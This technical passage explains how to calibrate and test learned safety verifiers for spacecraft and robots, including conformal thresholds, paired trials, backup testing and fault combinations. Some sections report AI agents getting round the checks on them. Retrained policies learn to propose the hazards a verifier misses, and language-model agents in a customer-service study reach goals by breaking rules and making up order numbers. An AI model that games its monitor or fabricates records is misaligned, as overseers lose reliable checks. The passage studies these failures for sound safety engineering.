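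Engineers can estimate how much a representation has lost from labelled actions alone. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian divide the representations and actions into *cells*, so that each cell contains similar situations and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous action. Four invented cells illustrate it:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazardous actions | Decision needed for no misses |
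|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 | accept |
| B | 300 | 0 | accept |
| C | 200 | 5 | refuse |
| D | 100 | 20 | refuse |

There are 1,000 safe actions, and 300 of them are in cells C and D, so the overlap is 30%.

A verifier that makes one decision per cell and misses no hazard in the data must refuse every cell that contains a hazard. Its false-refusal rate therefore cannot be lower than the overlap, and equals the overlap if it refuses no other cells. In the example, accepting cell C would reduce false refusals to 10%, but the verifier would then miss 5 of the 25 hazards (20%).

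The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If the cells are very small, each action has its own cell and the overlap is zero, however poor the representation. A comparison between representations is therefore fair only if the researchers divided them in the same way. A trained network can also distinguish actions within a cell, so its false-refusal rate can be lower than the overlap.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

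*Conformal calibration* is a way to set the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a chosen level δ. Engineers keep n hazardous actions out of training and compute the danger score of each. They multiply δ by n + 1, round down to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

If a new hazardous action comes from the same source as these n, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The verifier accepts the action only if its score is below the threshold, which requires the score to be among the k lowest. The chance of that is at most k/(n + 1), and therefore at most δ.

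The method needs k to be at least 1, so n has to be at least 1/δ − 1. That is 99 hazards for a miss rate of 1%, and about 7,160 for the 0.014% that the invented inspection satellite needs. Since 1 in 1,000 of that satellite's proposed actions is hazardous, its policy would have to propose about 7.2 million actions to produce 7,160 hazards. At 3,000 actions a month, that would take nearly 200 years, so the hazards could only come from a simulator.

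The bound holds for any danger score, but a poor score makes the filter refuse more safe actions. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had the robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Before calibration, the world model that used only colour images predicted a spill probability below 20% for over half of the movements that led to a spill. The researchers recorded 50 spills and set the threshold for a miss rate of 12%. In 50 further trials with a full bottle, the colour-only filter and a filter with a touch sensor both let through 14% of the pours. With an empty bottle, which could not spill, the colour-only filter refused 82% of the pours and the filter with the touch sensor refused 40%.

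δ is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn, and their own set may be an unlucky one. With 99 hazards and δ at 1%, the threshold is the lowest of the 99 scores. The true miss rate exceeds 3% if none of the 99 happens to fall in the lowest 3% of all hazard scores, and the chance of that is 0.97^99, or about 5%. The chance that it exceeds the intended 1% is 0.99^99, or about 37%.

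Likewise, after calibration on 7,160 hazards, there is still a 37% chance that the satellite's verifier misses more than 0.014% of hazards. For 95% confidence, the engineers would need to set the threshold at the lowest score among about 21,500 hazards. They need the larger sample to make a claim about the particular verifier that will fly, because 7,160 hazards support only a claim about how the method performs on average.

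### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used overlap and conformal calibration to compare three designs for the ball in the maze. In the first, they left the world model unchanged and trained a classifier on the representation that the planner uses. In the second, they trained the world model on the safety labels as well, so that the planner and verifier share a representation trained on both tasks. In the third, they trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone and gave its output only to the verifier. They calibrated each verifier for a miss rate of 2%, using one hazard from each of 598 episodes.

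They also built 600 pairs of scenes to test whether the verifiers responded to the block. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one and safe in the other.

| | Planner's representation | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Miss rate, all hazards | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
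| Miss rate, hazards caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| False-refusal rate | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals the planner reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three verifiers meet the 2% target within sampling error, but the first misses more than 15% of the hazards that the block causes. Its average miss rate is low because it can detect wall hazards from the ball's position and speed. The satellite's engineers would therefore have to calibrate the verifier separately for each type of failure, using enough hazards of each.

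The first design fails even though the block appears in the encoder's images. Its training already included the remedy that Toso and colleagues propose, an extra task in which the network must infer from the first and last representations which actions came between them. That task makes the encoder keep whatever the actions can change. The ball's pushes never move the block, which is probably why the encoder could drop it. Likewise, a satellite's thrusters do not move nearby debris.

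With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no verifier. Wall contacts fell from 37% of episodes to 6%, and block contacts from 11% to 1%. The other two verifiers allowed even fewer wall contacts but stopped the ball short of most goals.

The separate encoder's advantage depends on the target miss rate. At a miss rate of 20%, all three designs refused about 4% of safe actions. At 0.2%, the strictest level in the study, the verifier with the separate encoder refused 28% of them and the other two refused about 65%. The invented satellite needs a miss rate about 14 times lower than 0.2%.

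These results come from one maze and one world model, with random actions in the calibration data. They also depend on how well each classifier learned. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block had all the information it needed, yet at the 2% level it refused 26% of safe actions, more than the separate encoder's verifier did.

### When the calibration no longer applies

The rank argument holds only if the new hazard is *exchangeable* with the calibration hazards, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In practice, the new hazard has to come from the same mix of states, faults and policies as the calibration hazards.

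A new fault breaks this condition. Suppose engineers calibrate a verifier to miss 1% of hazards, using no examples with a stuck thruster. In flight a thruster sticks, half of the later hazards result from it, and the verifier misses 20% of those. The overall miss rate is then about 10%, which the engineers could not have learned from the calibration. An updated policy can cause the same problem by proposing hazards that the old policy rarely proposed. Engineers can also cause it by simulating mostly states close to the limit to speed up data collection. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian list the extension from random actions to a planner's actions as future work.

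The verifier also changes which states it has to judge, because each refusal leads to states that the policy alone would not have reached. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), researchers partly addressed this problem for a robot hand by collecting training data with the filter on, so that the data contained the same mix of normal and overridden actions as the later tests.

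The effect was large in a verifier for computer-use software. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, had a model check each action of an automated office task before it ran. Their calibration method sets the threshold by limiting false refusals, on the grounds that interruptions are worse for users than wrong actions. When they started the tasks from changed states, such as with a document closed, the verifier should have blocked 24 actions. One model let through 17 of them and another let through 6. The sample is small, but the first model also had the lower rate of false refusals, so anyone comparing the two on that rate alone would have chosen the less safe one.

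An *adaptive conformal filter* adjusts its threshold during operation to address the problem. In the version by Huriot and colleagues, the filter predicts a safety value for each action and recomputes it after the next observation. If the prediction overestimated safety by more than the current allowance, the filter becomes stricter. Otherwise, it relaxes slightly. Over a long run, the share of steps with such an error settles at a level the user chooses, even if conditions change.

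The guarantee is much weaker than it may appear because it still allows many errors. In a simulated driving test, the researchers set the allowed error level at 20% of steps. With their settings, the bound after T steps is 0.20 + 17/T, or about 23% after the 550 decisions of one orbit. The errors can also come all at once, and one of them could be the collision. In a harder driving task, an adaptive filter set to 10% had 20 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 140 for a fixed threshold. But the researchers counted a step as unsafe when the learned value function gave it a negative value, so errors in that function also affect the count.

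### Detecting that the world model is wrong

A verifier would be safer if it could detect when its world model no longer fits reality. One widely used signal is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task. Their predictions tend to match in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid. In tests with a robot arm, it anticipated hazards absent from its training data.

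Cao and Bansal found a case in which disagreement between networks gave no warning. In *When World Models Lie*, they trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks all made nearly the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues also failed to react, because it compares one output of the learned value function with another, and both were wrong in the same way. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar result in a driving simulator, where ensemble disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A satellite whose thrusters fire harder than expected presents much the same problem.

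Cao and Bansal's alternative uses the world model's observed error. At each step, their filter compares the model's predicted representation with the one the encoder computes from the new observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, searches inside that radius for the representation with the lowest safety value, and evaluates the action by that value. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter interferes little. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered away in time.

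They next simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 attempts, of which 1,286 had failed. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures of the methods they compared. When they changed the model's time step or fed it old observations, their filter had the highest success rate. The ensemble-based filter had fewer failures in these conditions, but it often brought the arm to a standstill.

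In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. When observations were delayed, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ensemble-based filter also prevented many failures.

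The main limitation for a spacecraft is that the filter can detect a fault only after the world model has made a wrong prediction, which is too late if the first burn with a faulty thruster is already hazardous. The method also took about 40 milliseconds per step on a powerful desktop graphics card, more than twice as long as the others, and flight processors are far slower. Its formal guarantee covers the radius, not safety. With the hardware settings, the guarantee allows the error to exceed the radius on 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks over time, and this bound holds with only 75% probability. It also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal note that the filter's recovery actions can break this condition.

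World models for spacecraft have so far had little testing of this kind. In *Orbit-Planner*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained one on 7,200 simulated flights of a small satellite among obstacles and tested its predictions on 800 more. A planner that used the model reached its target in 91.7% of 60 simulated episodes, compared with 55% for a policy that imitated recorded flights. The predictions followed the true path closely when the satellite hit nothing, but the error was substantially larger in periods that contained a collision, though the researchers don't say by how much. They take this as a sign that the model had learned how actions affect motion, but it also means that the model is least accurate in the cases a verifier exists to prevent. The verifier might still work if the model predicted the approach correctly and went wrong only after contact, which a test could check by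 measuring the error just before each collision. The model also predicts only two seconds ahead, while the inspector needs two minutes to stop from 1.2 m/s.

### Language models as verifiers

When a language model proposes the actions, one could ask a second language model to check them instead of training a verifier. Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) tried this with simulated household robots in *Think Twice, Act Once*. In their method, VegAS, the policy proposes 16 actions at each step and a verifier judges each one five times. The robot carries out the action with the highest average score, so VegAS ranks actions but never refuses all of them.

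With an untrained model as the verifier, the robots completed 64% of the tasks on one benchmark and 44% on another, compared with 65% and 44% without a verifier. The researchers then took successful runs, had a larger language model write a failed version of each, and trained the verifier on both. Success rates rose to 71% and 49%. The improvement therefore came from training on failures. The verifiers had only three or four billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models of late 2026. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes a related weakness in models used to judge web tasks. Without a special prompting method, the verifier approved flawed behaviour in 30% of the tasks.

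Singhi and colleagues also removed the camera image from the trained verifier's input. The robots still completed 71% of the tasks on the first benchmark, possibly because each proposed action came with the policy's written reasoning, which describes the scene. A verifier that relies on this description cannot detect an obstacle the description omits.

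## Measuring whether refused actions prevent harm

Engineers can score a verifier by comparing its decisions on recorded states and actions with the labels, then calculating a miss rate and a false-refusal rate. These rates don't measure what happens after each decision. Suppose the inspector satellite is 50 m from the keep-out zone and already closing at 0.95 m/s when its policy proposes a burn to 1.2 m/s. Refusing the burn is correct, and immediate braking would stop the inspector in 45 m. But if braking starts more than about five seconds late, the inspector enters the zone even though the refusal is scored as correct.

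Hobbs and colleagues criticise traditional spacecraft testing because it often replays pre-recorded data, which cannot show how the autonomy's decisions change the vehicle's later state. They recommend using *closed-loop tests*, in which each action changes the state used for the next decision, at every stage from simulation to orbit. These tests are especially important for a verifier because its refusals lead to states that don't appear in recordings of the policy running alone.

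### A trial with four arms

To find out whether refusals prevent harm, engineers can fly the same set of simulated flights in four versions, or arms:

- no verifier;
- fixed rules only;
- the learned verifier only;
- the fixed rules and the learned verifier together.

Each flight has a fixed starting state and list of faults, and it runs once in each of the four arms with the same policy and simulator. Conventional fault protection, such as a low-battery threshold, stays on in every arm because it will be on in real flight. Sensor noise and disturbances also have to match across arms. The runs diverge after the first refusal, so the simulator should fix the noise for each sensor and moment in advance. Otherwise one extra thruster command could change all the later random numbers.

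Pairing the flights shows which failures the verifier prevented and which it caused. Suppose 60 of 1,000 flights fail without a verifier and 15 fail with one. The totals show 45 fewer failures, but the pairs might show that the verifier prevented 50 and caused five new ones. Engineers can then replay those five flights to find out what went wrong.

Comparing the rules-only arm with the combined arm measures what the learned verifier adds. In the invented satellite's 24-month mission, fixed rules stop 65 of 72 hazardous actions. Suppose the learned verifier stops 64 of those 65 and only one of the other seven. Tested alone, it stops 90% of the hazardous actions, but adding it to the rules stops only one more. The learned-only arm is still useful because it shows how much protection would remain if a rule were set incorrectly.

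Small differences between the arms can produce a false benefit. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) reports attempts to replicate earlier work on safe learning. Some of the earlier studies had changed the starting conditions only for the safe methods, or had tuned only those methods. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

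The closest spacecraft example is *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, by Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub. Their simulated satellite decides when to take photographs, send data, charge its battery or slow its reaction wheels. It fails if the battery runs out or a wheel spins too fast. They compared flights with no protection, with hand-written rules, and with three kinds of *shield*, a check that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one. They computed the shields from a simplified model of the satellite's safe and unsafe states.

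Without protection, 49.8% of the satellites survived 90 orbits. With the hand-written rules, 99.67% survived, and with the computed shields, between 99.8% and 100% did. The computed shields overrode about 6% of actions and the rules about 1.5%. The survival figures are consistent with losing two satellites in 600 with the rules and one or none with each computed shield, a difference too small to rank them. The study did not test the rules and a computed shield together, so we can't tell from it what either adds to the other.

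Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub also compared only the satellites that survived all 90 orbits, and found that the protected ones earned about as much reward from photographs as the unprotected ones. They took this as a sign that the shields reduce reward very little. But the unprotected survivors may have had easier flights. A paired comparison, which runs the same flights with and without shields, would settle how much the shields reduce reward.

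### What to record

| Record | What to count |
|---|---|
| Failures | Flights that end in a defined failure, separately for each type |
| Misses | Hazardous actions that the verifier accepted |
| False refusals | Safe actions that the verifier refused |
| Delay | Time from the sensor reading until the backup takes effect, including the longest case |
| Backup failures | Flights in which the backup took over in time but a failure followed |
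| Mission completion | Work done, fuel used and time lost, including the worst flight |

Counting misses and false refusals requires a *reference judge*, a separate check on whether each action was hazardous. In a simulation, the judge can copy the state at each decision and run the proposed action followed by the backup from that copy. The judge's results also help explain failures. If a flight fails although the verifier missed no hazardous actions, engineers should look at the delay and the backup.

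A method with a good average can still have poor flights. Pilone and Bucchioni report that each of their inspection methods photographed about 98% of the target on average, but one learned agent photographed only 55% in its worst episode.

A shield can also prevent collisions while reducing the number of completed missions. In *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics*, Stephenson and Schaub simulated two satellites that had learned to inspect a third together. In 1,000 runs without a shield, 3.6% ended in a collision. The shield eliminated collisions, but the share of runs that ran out of time rose from zero to 6.8%, and the share that completed the inspection fell from 96.3% to 93.3%. Whether the shield is worth having depends on how much worse a collision is than an unfinished inspection.

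### How many hazards without a miss

A test with no misses does not show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent hazards without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A verifier with a miss rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

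| Miss rate to rule out | Independent hazards needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.014% (the invented satellite) | about 21,500 |

To support a 1% limit, engineers need 299 hazards if the verifier misses none and 473 if it misses one. They should set the number of hazards and the pass mark before testing. A verifier with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-hazard test. If engineers respond to each failure with a change that doesn't lower the miss rate, then retest with new hazards, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%.

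The formula requires independent tests, but successive time steps are not independent. Misses can cluster within a single approach, so 299 decisions from that approach may amount to little more than one test. If m decisions have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the roughly 550 decisions in one orbit to the equivalent of about ten.

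The safest approach is to count each flight once. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrate a filter for a simulated car this way, drawing one state at random from each drive. To certify the finished system, they count whole drives in which the car failed. If the software and simulator are deterministic, repeating an identical flight adds no information because it produces the same decisions.

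Separate flights also share the simulator, so if its thrusters are too strong, the error affects all 21,500 tests. The bound accounts only for random variation in which flights the engineers drew, not for errors in the simulator.

### Keep-out zones and barrier filters

Pilone and Bucchioni's filter cut keep-out violations from 33% of episodes to none in 2,000 episodes, so the upper bound on its violation rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

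This kind of filter, a *control barrier filter*, adjusts commands to keep a chosen quantity, h, from becoming negative. For the inspector,

h = √(2 × a_max × d) + v

Here d is the distance to the zone, a_max is the maximum braking acceleration, and v is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative during an approach. The square root is the highest speed from which the inspector can stop within d. At 50 m with braking of 0.01 m/s², this speed is 1 m/s. A closing speed of 0.8 m/s is therefore safe (h = 0.2), while 1.2 m/s is unsafe (h = −0.2).

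The filter allows h to fall while it is above zero, but not once it reaches zero. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's command. Engineers write this choice as a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve at each step.

No part of this filter is learned, so the result belongs in the rules-only arm of a trial. The 0.15% bound is also calculated from many episodes in which the filter had nothing to prevent. If the spacecraft would have entered the zone in a third of the filtered episodes without the filter, only about 660 of the 2,000 tested whether the filter could prevent entry, and the upper bound for those would be about 0.45%.

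The paper describes no tests with navigation errors, weakened thrusters or delayed commands. The filter calculates d from the estimated position, so an error in that position can make an unsafe approach look safe. The target was also a perfect sphere, whereas a damaged satellite may be tumbling with a solar panel sticking out.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (Yang and Ben-Larbi, 2026) tested a similar filter on a different task, turning a simulated satellite without pointing its telescope into a forbidden cone, such as one around the Sun. In 10,000 simulations, the filter reduced violations from 2.66% to none. That puts the violation rate below 0.03% of all turns, but only below about 1.1% of the turns that would have broken the constraint without the filter. The simulation had no external disturbances, so Yang and Ben-Larbi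 set the filter's allowance for them low.

Neither filter protects the fuel supply. Pilone and Bucchioni's world model did not include fuel, and neither tuning the reward nor changing how far ahead the agent planned fixed its high fuel use. A verifier built on that model and combined with the keep-out filter could pass a trial that counted only collisions, even if the inspector ran out of fuel.

The trial therefore has to count running out of fuel as a failure, and its flights have to be long enough for that to happen. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained their satellites in three-orbit episodes, but only the 90-orbit tests showed that half of the unprotected satellites would fail.

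### Testing the backup

An inspector spacecraft keeps drifting after it stops thrusting, so doing nothing near another object is not always a safe backup. One of Pilone and Bucchioni's agents could not distinguish safe drifts from unsafe ones because its position record left out where drifting had taken it. It learned to avoid drifting almost entirely and used 12.6 m/s of delta-v, while a planner that tracked the drift needed 3.4 m/s.

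Stephenson and Schaub's shield allows an inspector spacecraft to make a burn only if it could then drift indefinitely without hitting another spacecraft. If the policy later proposes an unsafe burn, the shield can safely cancel it because the inspector is already on a collision-free path. In 1,000 runs with two inspectors, each using a policy that ignored the other inspector, the shield reduced collisions from 15% to none. The guarantee assumes that the first path is safe, and the shield's orbital equations leave out atmospheric drag and the Earth's uneven gravity. The simulation included both effects and there were still no collisions, but errors from leaving them out would have more time to grow during a long drift.

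A braking backup also has to take over early enough. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested switching between a neural controller and a simpler one on a pendulum and a small rover. The paper warns that the simpler controller can recover only from certain states, so the switch has to happen before the system leaves them. Alternating between two controllers that look safe can also make a system unstable. A backup test should therefore include handovers that are late, repeated or made during a fault.

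Testing the backup can take more trials than testing the verifier. With a false-refusal rate of 2%, the hypothetical satellite uses its backup about 1,500 times in 24 months. To keep the total chance of a backup failure below 1%, the backup must fail no more than about once in 150,000 uses. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 450,000 independent trials without a failure. If the false-refusal rate fell to 0.1%, the satellite would use the backup about 143 times, and about 43,000 trials would be enough. Both trial counts assume that backup failures can take up the whole 1% limit, with no allowance for misses by the verifier.

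The ensemble study by Tabbara and colleagues shows that earlier refusals do not always improve safety. Their simulated car had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. They trained five filters, each with its own learned backup, and varied only the random starting weights. They calibrated each filter on 10,000 states and ran 50 trials.

| Filter | Trials with a collision or a car off the road |
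|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Five single filters | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22% |
| Ensemble, choosing a backup at every step | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping the backup it first chose | 6% |

The filter with a 22% violation rate had the largest safety margin after calibration, so it switched to its backup while the car was still far from danger. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the backup failed because its training included few such states.

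The ensemble refused an action only if all five filters classified the next state as unsafe. It then used the backup from the filter that gave the highest safety value. This protected the car from the worst filter but did not improve on the best one.

With only 50 trials, the differences between the better filters could be due to chance. The ensemble's two violations are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The gap between one violation and 11 is harder to explain by chance. The same training method produced both of those filters, so engineers cannot certify one trained network based on another's good result and have to test the network that will fly.

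A backup can also do harm by taking over unnecessarily. In the AMPLE-GNC tests, for example, a safe-hold mode suppressed a controller that could have continued.

### What refusals cost

How much a refusal hinders a task depends partly on whether the policy can find another way to do it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language-model agents that handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. The agents worked in a loop similar to that of a spacecraft policy with a verifier. A verifier checked each proposed step and returned refused ones with a reason, and the agent could try up to three times.

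Catching bad proposals was a poor guide to the result of the whole task. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and got stuck. In the shop tasks, the verifier caught 94% of one model's rule-breaking proposals, yet that model still reached the customer's goal by breaking a rule in about 21% of conversations, about the same as without a verifier. Many of these violations involved made-up customer or order numbers. In most settings, the verifier also more than doubled the amount of text the models processed.

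The 85% figure probably overstates the harm from refusals, because these agents were already weak. They completed only 21.3% of tasks in conversations without refusals or software errors, and 18.7% in conversations with refusals but no software errors. The comparison is not paired, and harder tasks may lead to more refusals. The models had 9 and 20 billion parameters, and much larger models may recover more often.

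Unlike an office agent, which fails its task when it gets stuck, an inspector spacecraft keeps moving. If its policy keeps proposing the same unsafe burn, the backup is in effect flying the spacecraft. The trial should therefore record what the policy proposes after each refusal and how long the backup stays in control.

Refusals can add very little delay when the policy can adapt. Yang and Ben-Larbi's filter increased the average time to complete a turn from 27.8 to 28.5 seconds. A more cautious setting increased it to 37.2 seconds and raised the share of unfinished turns to 0.70%, compared with 0.32% without a filter. Both settings prevented every violation, so the extra caution had no measured benefit.

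*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to respect the safety limits directly. This may not hold for a learned verifier, because it also refuses some safe actions. If one of those actions is the only good way to photograph part of the target, more training will not recover the lost pictures.

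### Retraining the policy

Training a policy together with its verifier can reduce refusals. The policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides by their filter. But the policy proposes different actions after this training, so a trial run before it no longer measures the verifier's miss rate on those actions.

Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 hazardous actions in a test and the verifier misses 20. Engineers then retrain the policy with the verifier in place, and the policy learns to avoid the kinds of action that the verifier refused but still proposes the kinds it missed. The verifier now misses 100% of the hazardous actions proposed, and its refusals of hazardous actions have fallen to zero, which could be mistaken for progress. If the missed actions also earn a high reward, the policy may propose them more often than before.

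The no-verifier arm also changes if the policy has learned to depend on the verifier, as agents did in the Air Force programme. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft-docking tests, agents trained with runtime assurance docked successfully in 92% of attempts with it on and 34% with it off. Penalising the agents for interventions during training narrowed the gap, with success rates of 73% and 46%. In a three-dimensional version of the task, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with runtime assurance on or off. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), one policy trained with a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes without it. An additional training step that taught the policy to act safely without the filter eliminated those collisions in the original setting.

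If a trial only switched off the filter for the first policy, which was trained with it, the filter would appear to prevent almost every collision, even though training with it had helped create the danger. The no-verifier arm should therefore also include the policy engineers would fly if they had no verifier.

The same shield can override one policy's actions far more often than another's. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's computed shields overrode about 6% of the actions of a policy that had learned to manage its battery and wheels, but about 38% for one trained without those limits. If an update raised a policy's override rate from 6% to 38%, the backup would act more than six times as often. Engineers would need to repeat all four arms after such an update, with flights not used in the retraining.

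## Testing rare combinations of faults

Each flight in a four-arm trial has a list of faults, and engineers have to decide what to put on it. Single faults are the natural place to start, but two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the navigation software places the inspector satellite 50 m from the keep-out zone, and the policy proposes a burn to 0.8 m/s:

| Fault | True distance to the zone | Distance needed to stop | Burn |
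|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | 32 m | safe |
| Thrusters at 75% strength | 50 m | 43 m | safe |
| Range sensor reads 15 m too far | 35 m | 32 m | safe |
| Both | 35 m | 43 m | hazardous |

A verifier could pass every single-fault test and still accept this burn when both faults are present. Conventional fault protection may not help either. Engineers have traditionally designed it to tolerate only one fault at a time, according to *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, a 2025 JPL poster by Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues.

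### Building the test space

The *test space* is the set of conditions from which engineers choose their tests. It needs to include how severe each fault is, as well as whether the fault is present. At 75% strength, the thrusters can still stop the inspector from 0.8 m/s within 50 m, but below 64% they need more distance. Engineers who compared only full strength with 75% would wrongly conclude that weak thrusters make no difference. They can instead find the severity at which the reference judge's answer changes, then test on both sides of that point.

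The timing of a fault also affects what the test measures. If a thruster weakens before the burn, the test shows whether the verifier detects the fault. If it weakens 30 seconds into the burn, the verifier could not have detected the fault when it accepted the burn, so the test shows how much margin the verifier leaves. Engineers need to decide before the test whether to count such an acceptance as a miss.

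The policy may propose few dangerous actions during a test, so testers can also substitute actions of their own. A 2019 poster from JPL on hazard analysis has a useful list of variations: a wrong action, a missing one, and one that starts or ends too early or too late. For the weak thruster and the faulty range sensor, the test space might then look like this:

| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
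| Order of the faults | thruster first, sensor first, both at once | 3 |
| Loss of thrust | slight, moderate, complete | 3 |
| Sensor error | slight, moderate, complete | 3 |
| Operating mode | inspecting, changing orbit, charging, contacting the ground | 4 |
| Lighting | sunlight, eclipse | 2 |
| Battery charge | low, medium, full | 3 |
| Proposed action | correct, wrong, missing, early start, late start, early end, late end | 7 |

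Multiplying the numbers gives 4,536 conditions for one pair of faults. Some may be impossible, but engineers should be cautious about deleting any, because a fault can put a spacecraft into a state that its software normally prevents.

### How often faults coincide

With 20 types of fault, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets in all, counting the one with no faults. Engineers can't test them all, but most would almost never occur if the faults were independent. If each fault then had a 1% chance of being present in a given month, the chance of exactly k faults would be C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults from 20.

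| Faults present in a month | Subsets | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81.8% |
| One | 20 | 16.5% |
| Two | 190 | 1.6% |
| Three or more | 1,048,365 | 0.1% |

On these figures, the 190 pairs account for about 94% of the months with more than one fault, which is a good reason to test pairs first. The invented satellite's safety claim is weak here because it covers at most one faulty sensor or thruster at a time. If all 20 faults are sensor or thruster faults, the satellite has about a one-in-three chance of at least one month in its 24 with more faults than the claim covers.

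The estimate assumes that every fault clears by the end of the month, but permanent faults accumulate. If no fault ever clears, the satellite has about four faults on average after 24 months, and a 95% chance of at least two.

Multiplying two faults' rates to estimate how often they coincide assumes that the faults are independent, which is false if they share a cause. Two independent faults that each have a 1% monthly chance coincide in 1 month in 10,000. But if a dip in supply voltage upsets both the range sensor and the thruster electronics in 1 month out of 200, the two faults coincide in about 1 month in 200, which is 50 times as often. Each fault can still have an overall rate of 1%, with half of its occurrences due to the dip, so an engineer looking at either device's fault rate would see no change.

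Radiation can have the same effect. Slides from the University of Florida (2025) list electrostatic discharge, bit flips and reboots among the failures that space weather causes. One storm could therefore corrupt a sensor reading while the computer that should check it is restarting. The test space should include these shared causes as well as the individual faults. For a voltage dip, testers would lower the simulated voltage and let the simulator work out which devices reset and in what order. If the simulator doesn't model the power supply, testers have to choose the group of faults by hand.

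### Measuring which combinations the tests contain

Engineers testing conventional flight software often measure how much of the code their tests run. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that this doesn't work for neural networks because their behaviour comes from connections formed during training on large amounts of data, rather than from decisions written into the code. A single input can run nearly every line of a neural verifier's code, so full code coverage would show almost nothing about which hazards the verifier recognises.

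*Combinatorial coverage* is the share of possible combinations of input settings that appear in the tests. The four tests below have the same coverage figures as an example in Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, but use spacecraft conditions in place of its letters.

| Test | Stuck thruster | Eclipse | Low battery | Blinded star tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
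| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Each condition occurs in at least one test, but most pairs of conditions are only partly covered. There are six pairs, and each has four combinations of yes and no. Only two pairs, eclipse with star tracker and battery with star tracker, appear in all four combinations, so coverage is 2 out of 6, or 33%. Counting individual combinations instead gives 19 out of 24, or 79%. Eclipse and low battery always occur together, so a verifier that used only the lighting, without checking the battery, could pass all four tests. The tests also never include a stuck thruster during an eclipse.

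Kuhn and colleagues originally developed the method to analyse tests of spacecraft software. Engineers had prepared 7,489 tests for one NASA spacecraft, covering normal operation, faults and performance, but had not designed them for combinatorial coverage. The tests involved 82 variables, most of them on/off. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests contained every combination of values, and for about 98% they contained at least three quarters of the combinations. About 600 of the roughly 3,300 pairs therefore had at least one untested combination.

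NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives results for tests with the same 82-variable configuration and for a separate set of tests of spacecraft component control:

| Variables combined | Spacecraft control | Component control |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.0% | 96.2% |
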